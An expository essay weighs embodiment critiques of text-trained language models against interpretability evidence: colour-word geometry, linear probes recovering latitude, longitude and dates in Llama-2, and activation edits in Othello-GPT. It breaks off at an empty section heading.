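# World models inside text-trained language models as a reply to embodiment critiques

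## What embodiment critics say text-trained models lack

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous collection of text to predict how a passage continues. Critics in the embodied-cognition tradition, which holds that thinking depends on a body that perceives and acts, say such training cannot produce knowledge of the world. They argue that a system trained only on words learns how they go together but nothing about what they describe. As evidence against this view, researchers have found structure matching colours, maps and the state of a game board inside systems that had never seen any of these.

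The complaint that a model without a body lacks knowledge of the world combines four distinct claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. The structure claim is that text-trained models hold only surface correlations, with no organised model of the world. The reference claim is that nothing learned from text alone connects the word "coconut" to coconuts. The experience claim is that text leaves out what people know through the senses and the body. The action claim is that knowing the world consists partly in being able to act in it with a body, so even complete information would not be enough.

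The claim about structure is the easiest to test by experiment. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) write that models built from co-occurrence, the record of which words appear near which others, "blindly search for symbolic co-occurrences void of meaning". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and persistent critic of language models, still makes a similar argument. In his latest version, described in IT之家's Chinese-language report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child takes in through sight. Nearly all public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly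 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, and that models trained on it lack a solid grasp of physics, cause and space.

The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than LeCun draws. It shows that text is not a uniquely large source of data. Byte counts don't measure how much of the world's structure one can recover from those 100 terabytes.

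### The octopus

The best-known argument for the reference claim comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers use expressions to get across, and they point out that intents are about something outside language. Understanding means recovering the intent from the expression.

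Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands. But it is superb at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it predicts very accurately how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

O manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It may have noticed that the two words appear in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and that B tended to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple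 of sticks and begs for help making a weapon from them. To help, O would need to map words onto sticks and bears, which it can't do. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story has two conclusions. The first is that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because it has only ever had signals to go on. The second is a prediction that O's use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who knows what the words stand for. This prediction now looks wrong in the case of the bear, because a present-day chatbot gives the castaway sensible advice. The point about the coconut doesn't depend on the prediction, so defenders of language models still have to answer it, and philosophers have offered several answers.

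Bender and Koller also give a stricter variant of the octopus thought experiment, in which a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what programs do when they run, and is then asked to execute a program. They admit that the test is ridiculous but say that this is the point, because the training data leave out what the model would need to pass it. Colleagues objected that real code contains unit tests, lines in which a programmer asserts what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner equipped to recognise such lines would have partial access to meaning.

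Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined the limits of that partial access in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They proved that a learner with unlimited access to such assertions can work out which expressions are equivalent if every expression has the same value in every context. They also constructed a family of languages in which values change with context, as a variable's value does in a program, and for which no finite number of assertions is enough to determine equivalence. Their proofs do not cover natural languages.

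Their standard is also strict, since the learner must get every case right. In trained models, the effect seems to be a matter of degree. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, a 2022 follow-up, reports that models became substantially worse at emulating meaning when an artificial logic language was made context-dependent.

### What the senses and the body add

Bisk and colleagues accept that text carries a good deal of meaning, but argue that models trained on it miss what people never write down. If everyone can see that the cat landed quietly, nobody mentions it, so that information is missing from the corpus (the body of text). They sort learners by "world scope", which widens in five steps: a curated corpus, the whole internet's text, perception, embodiment, and social life.

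Embodiment critics ask, for example, whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with a small text corpus can learn little more than that all three are nouns for things people can hold. Internet text may add that oranges and baseballs roll. Seeing the objects helps a learner judge how far each one deforms, but can mislead it about the force required, because people treat baseballs much more roughly. Only a learner that has handled them appreciates both that the orange and the baseball have similar texture and weight and that the orange and the banana both have a peel and an edible inside.

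The trouble with this as evidence is that Bisk and colleagues have just written the answer down. Any fact that fits in a sentence can get into a corpus, and a model can pick it up there. Their stronger point is about knowledge that is "intuitive, possibly incommunicable by language", and a written exam is a poor instrument for finding out whether a model lacks that. People who were born blind offer a rough guide to how much language can carry. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review studies in which blind people's knowledge of what animals look like agreed with sighted people's on most dimensions and diverged on colour. So language conveys a lot about appearance, unevenly. (A blind person still has touch, hearing and a body, which a text-trained model does not.)

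In another example, which overlaps with the claim about action, Bisk and colleagues ask whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate would make the better frisbee. They expect even a learner with endless video to fail, because it has never thrown anything and cannot test a guess by trying it.

The philosopher and psychologist Anthony Chemero makes the fullest version of the action claim. In *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023), Chemero grants that computers are intelligent if intelligence means solving hard problems, but objects to treating language models as a theory of how people think. People are living bodies among other people, in a material and cultural setting, and things matter to them because they have to keep themselves alive there. Chemero says language models "don't give a damn" (quoted in the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its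 maker*, 2023) and don't know what their own sentences mean.

*It takes a body to understand the world*, published in The Conversation, gives a more everyday version of this argument. Understanding "paper sandwich wrapper" partly means grasping what someone with hands could do with one, such as scrunching it into a ball to play hoops or covering their hair with it. People can put part of this into words, and a model can repeat it. Chemero's point about caring is of a different kind. Finding a map or colour wheel inside a network would not count against it, because Chemero never said that the network lacked information.

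One can hold the reference claim without the action claim, roughly as Ma and Narayanan (2026) do in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They argue that intelligence requires grounding, the connection between a word and what it stands for outside language, but not presence in physical space. Their example is a software agent that earns money online. It has no body, yet it acts and gets feedback from something outside its own symbols. They allow that physical intuition may need a body, but deny that intelligence needs physical intuition.

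### Looking inside a model

Fluent output does little to settle whether a model makes sense of things. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a paper sympathetic to the embodied view, concedes that language models now show a competence that embodied theories had long held to be impossible without a living being's point of view. Either the models make sense of things without a body, or this competence never required making sense of things, and their behaviour is consistent with both. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a stored table, and few people would say that it had a model of the game. So a reply to the structure claim has to show how the model gets its answers.

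In next-word prediction, a network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, adjusts the network's internal settings to make that token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody gives the network a map or a colour chart. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in successive layers. If it uses a model of the world while processing a sentence, that model should be found in these activations.

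A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen fact from activations. To look for latitude, they run thousands of place names through the network, record the activations **a** for each, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**a** + *b* comes close to the true latitude. They then test the same weights on places they left out of the fitting. This is called a linear probe because it uses only a weighted sum. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the latitude itself from partial information in the activations. But even a linear probe has many weights when the lists of activations are long, and it can find a pattern that the network never uses.

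A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so researchers also intervene. They stop the computation partway, change the activations so that the probe would give a different reading, and let the network finish. If the output changes in the way expected from the new reading, the network was using that information, but if the output stays the same, it may not have been.

### When structure counts as a world model

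Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, built a definition of "world model" out of these methods. It starts with a world *W*. Some process of observation, α, turns the world into data *X*. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the data into activations *Z*, and the rest turns the activations into an output *Y*. The activations contain a world model if there is a simplified description of the world, the model state *M*, that one can reach by two routes with the same result. A person can look at the world and write the description down, which is the function φ. Or one can go through the data and the activations and apply a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe:

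φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for each state *w* of the world.

In practice the two sides need only match approximately. Both φ and *g* have to be simple, because otherwise any function of the activations would qualify, with its output as *M*.

Their worked example is a network that Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The three found a single neuron in it whose value tracked whether a review was favourable as well as the best purpose-built systems of the day. The world is the reviewers and their feelings, the data are the characters they typed, and the model state is the writer's sentiment. A human labeller supplies φ by reading the review and judging whether it is favourable, and *g* reads the neuron's value.

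Li and colleagues add three tests to exclude trivial cases. They count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read the same information directly from the input. This test is harder to pass than it sounds, because word co-occurrence counts already contain rough linear information about facts such as which capital belongs to which country. The result also depends on which functions count as equally simple. No single character in a review shows whether it is positive, so the neuron that tracks sentiment passes when compared with functions that read single characters. It looks less impressive when compared with a weighted count of words like "great" and "refund", which would predict sentiment fairly well.

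An internal model is "emergent" if the output a network was trained to produce did not force the network to form it. Radford and colleagues found sentiment represented inside a network they had trained to predict characters, even though the next character by itself carries almost no information about the writer's mood. The finding would have been no surprise if they had trained the network to score sentiment.

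The remaining test, called "causal", requires the network to use the model state in producing its output. Radford and colleagues checked this by holding the neuron at a fixed value while the network generated text. Human readers judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. Sentiment doesn't determine the next character, so this is a partial model. A later paper also questioned the neuron's role, but Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.

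A finding that passes all three tests is a direct reply to the structure claim, at least for the part of the world it covers. It is not a direct reply to the reference claim, because a human labeller ties the neuron to actual feelings. Bender and Koller anticipated such evidence, arguing that internal representations may reflect aspects of meaning but lack an interpretation that ties them to the world.

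Li and colleagues' definition also does not answer the action claim, by design. It requires only that a network represent the current state of the world, and they leave predicting the results of actions to future work. The world models that LeCun called for in Seoul are more demanding. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), they learn physical and causal regularities and predict what an action will lead to. A network could therefore pass every test above without being a world model in LeCun's sense.

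Most leading models now train on images as well as text, and critics now target these models too. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’* reports on work by Akila Kadambi and colleagues, who criticise systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They showed several leading models a few dots arranged to suggest a person in motion, a display that even newborns recognise as human. Several models failed, and one took the dots for a constellation. The researchers' objection is that the models lack bodies, which has little to do with text. If a current model reasons well about space, it may have learned to do so from images, so defenders who want to show what text alone can teach have to test models trained only on text, even where these are older and much weaker.

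## Colour, place and date in models trained on ordinary text

Two studies brought colour and geography into this argument. In 2021 a group led from Copenhagen compared a language model's representations of colour words with human colour vision. In 2023 two researchers at MIT looked for latitude, longitude and dates inside language models. Both studies used text-trained models that are long outdated.

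### Colour words

Colour makes a good test because psychologists have measured how people see it. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, started with a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space with axes for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB tracks how different they look to people.

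The networks were BERT and RoBERTa, trained to fill in missing words, and ELECTRA, trained to spot words that had been swapped for others. The researchers put each colour word into sentences such as "the skirt is red", ran them through a network and averaged the activations into one list of numbers, or vector, per word. They then compared the vectors with CIELAB in two ways.

One test compared how similar each pair of the 18 most common colour words was inside the network with how similar the pair was in CIELAB. Kendall's τ measured how well the two rankings of pairs matched, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With the words in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.23 and 0.26, and RoBERTa reached 0.33 on bare words. A τ of 0.25 means that the rankings match on about 62 of every 100 comparisons, where chance would give 50. Most of the agreement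 came from broad clusters. BERT's vector for "violet" was close to "purple" and "lavender" and far from "olive" and "gray", as in human vision, but the order within clusters did not match consistently.

The other method used a linear map. The researchers gave each chip a vector by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. They fitted a map from these vectors to CIELAB positions and tested it on chips they had left out. They then subtracted the score of a control in which they had shuffled the positions among the chips. The best result was 0.78, for ELECTRA. A score of 1 would mean that the map explained all the variation in colour and the control explained none.

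That number is weaker evidence than it appears. If 40 people call a chip "green" and 11 call it "turquoise", its vector is 40 parts "green" to 11 parts "turquoise", and those proportions come from people who could see the chip. The map only has to assign a colour to each of 18 words. The vectors have so many dimensions that it could do this for almost any 18 vectors, perhaps even random ones, though a penalty on large weights limits this somewhat. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also destroys the information that came from the people who named the chips.

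The baselines fit this suspicion. Abdou and colleagues also tried plain co-occurrence statistics, which record how much more often than chance a colour word appears within one, two or three words of every other word. These scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the linear map, but only 0.11 to 0.17 on the similarity tables, which are the better evidence. However, fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.23 on the tables, about the same as BERT.

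Warm colours such as red and yellow fitted better than blues and greens. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this reflects how people talk. Earlier work had found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about tend to be warm-coloured while backgrounds tend to be cool. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" or "Black Death", fitted worse. Colour words that appeared more often in statements of the form "the banana is yellow" fitted no better, although such statements are the closest that ordinary text comes to the assertions Merrill and colleagues studied.

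Later work found the match to be fragile. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, repeated the comparison on some 950,000 colour names made up by people online, such as "mysterious skyscape". The match was low, and lower still for more subjective names. Yet the same models did surprisingly well when given a few examples and asked to fill in the comparative between two names, such as whether "rotten meat red" is darker or lighter than "ripe red pepper". *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that in newer multilingual models the match peaks in the middle layers and then collapses, probably because the last layers are devoted to choosing the next word. The match was three to four times as strong for descriptions with a basic colour word ("bright red") as for those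 without one ("dull teal").

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map. They assembled six datasets of names, each with a known position or date, and ran every name through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion adjustable settings. They recorded the activations at the last token of the name and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses weights **W** to minimise

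‖**Y** − **AW**‖² + λ‖**W**‖²

where **A** holds the activations, **Y** the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising. They scored the probe by R² on names it had not seen. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

| Names | Number | R², 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Places in the USA | 29,997 | 0.86 |
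| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher in larger models. Nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones, so a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to recover the information. The probes did worst on places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to form detailed maps of single cities, but *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little coherent spatial organisation of Los Angeles in models without special training for the task.

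### Two cities in France

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a serious problem with the world map. Suppose a network has no map, only a label for each country. Lille, near the Belgian border, lies at latitude 50.6, and Marseille, on the Mediterranean, at 43.3. The "in France" label is on for both, and nothing else in the activations indicates where they are. Fitting the probe on many French places gives the label a weight of about 46.5, the latitude of the middle of the country. The probe then puts both cities at 46.5, about four degrees off for Lille and three for Marseille. Errors of that size hardly lower R² on a map of the whole world.

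A probe fitted to the true coordinates of every country could produce a reasonably accurate world map even if the network supplied only a label for each country. The map's geometry, such as France lying north of Algeria and west of Germany, would then come from the probe.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than any Llama-2 model scored, so an R² of 0.91 cannot by itself show that a network encodes anything finer than the country.

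Gurnee and Tegmark replied by fitting probes with one country left out at a time. If the network had only country labels, a probe fitted without France would have no weight for the French label and could not place Lille. They measured the error for Lille as the share of places whose predicted positions were nearer to Lille's true location than Lille's own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error was 0.071 with the country included and 0.164 with it left out. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. For New York, the error with a whole borough left out was 0.433, close to chance.

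They rightly called this weak evidence. A network's labels for places need not follow national borders. It might have one label for western Europe, one for the Mediterranean and one for French-speaking places, and a probe trained without France could then place it roughly from Belgium and Spain. Barenholtz left out whole continents instead, and every method did worse than always guessing the average position. I would not read too much into that failure either way, because a linear probe can also fail on an unseen continent when the network's map is curved.

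Barenholtz removed everything about country that a linear probe could read from the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model. A new probe fitted to what remained still put places in roughly the right order within their countries, with a correlation of about 0.55 for latitude. For the French example, this means the network does hold some information that separates Lille from Marseille, though that information contributes little to the overall score. The results for dates were worse, because the network barely ordered historical figures within a century, and knowing a figure's century is enough for an R² that rounds to 1.00.

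### What word counts already contain

In 2009, long before large language models, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from how often words appear together in text. Gurnee and Tegmark responded that such work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

Barenholtz tested that answer on their own data, replacing the network with fixed word vectors, which summarise the words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places, against 0.87 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Some of the gap arises because averaging word vectors does not distinguish between places with the same name, such as Washington. Using one fixed vector per Wikipedia article raised the score to 0.79. The network was still much more precise, with a median error of about 760 kilometres against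 2,450. The clues to location can be mundane. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings like "learnt" and "centred", and names of places further west had vectors closer to those of American universities.

A probe can partly predict locations even from an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for the coordinates of Manhattan intersections in a trained network, and about 0.5 in a network of the same design with random weights. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for these scores.

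For reasons like these, Li and colleagues say it would take more work to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's map is "learned" in the sense of their test, which asks whether an equally simple function could have read the map from the input. The result depends largely on what counts as the input. Lille's latitude can't be read from the letters of its name, so a network that gets only the name must have picked up the location in training. But if the input is the record of which words occur together across the whole corpus, it already contained a rough map.

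Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how it gets there. Their assumption is that the chance of two words appearing together depends on how far apart the things they name are:

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) · C(distance between *i* and *j*)

After adjusting for how common each month's name is, April and May appear together in text as often as October and November, because both pairs are one month apart. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors fitted to such counts must consist of sines and cosines of the position in the year. The largest sine and cosine together place the twelve months on a circle. Years in history form an open curve, and places form a bent sheet. A linear probe can recover position from these sines and cosines, and it becomes more accurate as it uses more of them. The proofs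 cover simple word vectors, but the predicted shapes also matched those in large language models.

The months still formed a circle even after every co-occurrence of one month with another was deleted. Enough other words are associated with a season, as "ski" is with December and "beach" is with August, to recover the order of the months.

The co-occurrence objection therefore weakens the claim about the network, because much of what a probe finds there could have come from counting words, but it strengthens the claim that text carries the structure of the world. People mention places together because the places are near each other, so the counts have the shape of a map, although Bisk and colleagues dismissed co-occurrences as meaningless. A critic who says that a probe has found "only" co-occurrence has conceded that co-occurrence contains a map, so for the claim about text, the contrast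 between surface correlations and an organised model disappears. The critic can still say that the network did little of the organising.

Image models provide similar evidence. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on pictures with captions and models trained on pictures alone. On landmarks, one captioned model reached an R² of 0.70, while a larger picture-only model trained on the same collection reached 0.14. For this kind of knowledge, at least, text adds a great deal that models don't readily learn from pictures alone, regardless of how many bytes each contains.

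These results don't bear on the reference claim, because text can yield a map even of a place that doesn't exist. In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

### Whether the network uses the map

Gurnee and Tegmark ran a few limited tests of whether the model uses its representations of place and date. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a single neuron whose value tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, with a correlation of 0.77. They fixed it at a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", and changing this neuron alone could change the predicted decade for all three works they show. They also switched off individual "space neurons". For one of these, many of the predictions that worsened most were of the word "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna,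 which is as consistent with a label for Europe as with a map. They say they found an ingredient of "a dynamic causal world model", not a complete one.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, ran a much larger version of the date experiment on the same model. Modell fitted a curve, instead of a straight line, through the activations for release dates, then pushed the activations for 1,400 works along it towards each year from 1950 on. The model's answers shifted towards the target year, most strongly for pushes at about the eighth or fourteenth of its 32 layers, and not at all for pushes from the twentieth layer on. This is good evidence that the model uses its representation of dates. Modell did not run this test on places. The shape fitted to places separated many US states from one another, much as the label hypothesis would predict.

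Other follow-ups study the relative positions of objects. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". After they compressed the activations to a few dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "right" was close to "diagonally above and right". Adding one of these directions to the activations made the model name the corresponding position in 74.3% of trials. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% for "behind". However, a trial counted as a success if the model produced the right word, so an intervention that only made the word "left" more likely would succeed even if it did not move an object in an internal model of the scene. The study also tested only static layouts.

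Word counts from the training text cannot supply a layout that someone has just invented. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) described arrangements of objects to text-only models in sentences like "The ball is left of the plane", shuffling the order and wording. They looked for a projection of the activations in which the distance between two objects gave the number of steps between them and the direction gave the relation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.8 at best on new arrangements. Scores for relations reached 0.5 to 0.7 across the five kinds of structure they tried, which included family trees and metro maps. An untrained network scored close to zero on both. Neighbouring objects share a sentence, which may help with distance but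 does not reveal which object is on the left. Changing the activations along these directions also shifted the models' answers. Performance fell as the researchers added objects, and for metro maps the score for relations fell by more than half with two more stops. Stronger causal evidence comes from a board game, where researchers can compute the true state after every move.

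## How Othello-GPT tracks a board it has never seen

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

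Othello is a harder test than a map because its discs flip. Lille stays at latitude 50.6, so a network can store its position once, but a disc on square E6 may change colour several times in a game. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same contrast between static facts and a changing world. After 30 moves of a game nobody has played before, a network has to work out the colour of E6 from the moves.

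In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in written records of Othello games. Each record is a list of up to 60 tokens from a vocabulary of 60, with one token for every square except the four filled at the start. To the network these tokens are arbitrary. The data doesn't specify that B4 and C4 are neighbours, that discs have colours, or that there is a board. The network started from random weights. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games.

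The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, against 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship version chose one 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a new network without any game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. Some of the withheld games pass through boards that other openings also reach, but the network receives only moves, and it had not been trained on those sequences.

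### Reading the board

A probe classified each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% on the trained network, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained one. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, had an error rate of only 1.7% at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

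Only the nonlinear probe succeeded, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe may have computed the board itself. The untrained network partly answers this objection, because its activations also carry traces of the moves, yet the same kind of probe could not recover the board from them. But the trained network might still have done only part of the computation, with the probe doing the rest.

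Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. The network doesn't code discs as black or white. It codes them as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The network stores

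*m* = *c* × *t*

so the colour is *c* = *m* × *t*. A weighted sum of activations can't multiply *m* by *t*. From the linear probe's point of view, the direction that means "black" reverses after every move, and over a whole game the two directions cancel out. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, which is why it succeeded. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as mine, yours or empty, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network. The coding makes sense in hindsight, since the rule for a legal move is identical for both players once one describes the board this way.

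High accuracy can mislead here, as it did with the map of the world. Much of an Othello board is easy to guess because whoever placed a disc often still owns it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the linear probe with a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The probe covered 92% of the distance between that baseline and a perfect score. So the network follows the flips, and the finding does well on the test of whether a world model is "learned", where the map was doubtful.

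### Changing one disc

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed it in the middle of the computation. In their illustration they switch E6 from white to black. Suppose that Black is to move and that E6 and its neighbour D6 are both white. E5 is black, while C6, F6 and E7 are empty. Black can play E7, because that traps E6 between E7 and E5. Black can't play C6, because the row of white discs next to it ends at an empty square. (Assume that no other line matters.)

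The researchers run the network on the moves so far and stop it partway. They adjust the activations in small steps, each chosen to push the probe's output for E6 towards "black", until the probe classifies E6 as black. Then they let the network continue. If it uses the board, it should stop predicting E7, because a move there would no longer trap a white disc. It should also start predicting C6, which would now trap D6 against E6.

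Editing a single layer isn't enough because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the next layer flipped the disc back. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from their starting point to the last.

They tested 1,000 such cases. In each, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. In the example, a network that ignored the edit would make two errors, E7 and C6. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, so the position could not have come up in the training data, but the average still fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

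Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding a direction to the model's activations. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, left an average of 0.02.

This is much better causal evidence than the experiments on places, dates and directions provided. When the researchers changed the colour of E6, the predictions for other squares changed as the rules of Othello require, so the edit did more than make one particular answer more likely.

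### A board made of rules of thumb

Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, Othello-GPT often works out the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. From about move 30, the correct set of moves increasingly appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. This was true even when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal. The network probably uses a shortcut, because most empty squares are legal moves towards the end. But editing its internal board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

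A more basic objection concerns how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, reports that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might mark C4 as flipped if a player has just taken B4 and certain nearby squares are occupied. The analysts could not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there is none. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later used decision trees to look for single neurons that follow such rules.

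Othello-GPT has to compute the board from the whole list of moves at once. It can't update the board after each move, as a person would, because information passes through only eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves. One reader, commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, similarly argued that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best this design allows.

How much the objection matters depends on what counts as a world model. Othello-GPT probably lacks one if a world model must contain the laws of the game in compact form. But the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires a representation of the current state that the network then uses, and under that definition it does not matter how the network arrives at the state. The objection also does not save the structure claim, because local rules that together give the correct colour of nearly every square are not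 well described as surface correlations, even if each rule is crude.

### Whether the board is coherent

A network could predict legal moves almost perfectly and still have a poor model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

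They proposed two tests that examine longer continuations. The compression test takes two different sequences of moves that lead to the same board and checks whether the network then allows the same continuations. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different boards and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are legal on one board but not on the other. They also forced detours by replacing the network's chosen move with another legal one at random points, then checking whether it could finish the game without an illegal move. They ran all three tests on the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained.

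| Test | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction (share of differences found) | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Legal games, 50% replaced | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The network behind the famous results passes Vafa and colleagues' tests. The championship network fails them badly, although a nonlinear probe could read the board from it with an error rate of about 9%. Part of this failure comes from the tests, which count a continuation as allowed only if the network gives each move a probability above 1%. A network that has learned to imitate experts should give legal but terrible moves less than that. The detours don't have this problem because they require only legal play.

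The successful network learned from well over 100 times as many games as the other, as well as from a different kind, and the number of games matters a great deal. When other researchers trained seven kinds of network on 200,000 random games, the error rates were between 14% and 21%, worse than the championship network's 5%.

Other results suggest that the variety of the training data matters as well. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained on 31 million near-shortest routes predicted legal turns almost every time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection in 92% of cases, yet its compression score was 0.05. A network trained on 91 million random walks through the same streets scored 0.50 on compression and was nearly perfect on distinction. The street map the researchers reconstructed from this second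 network's routes still contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A network can therefore have a good probe score and an incoherent map, and the probe results for Llama-2's world map were never tested this way.

### Whether the board is useful for anything else

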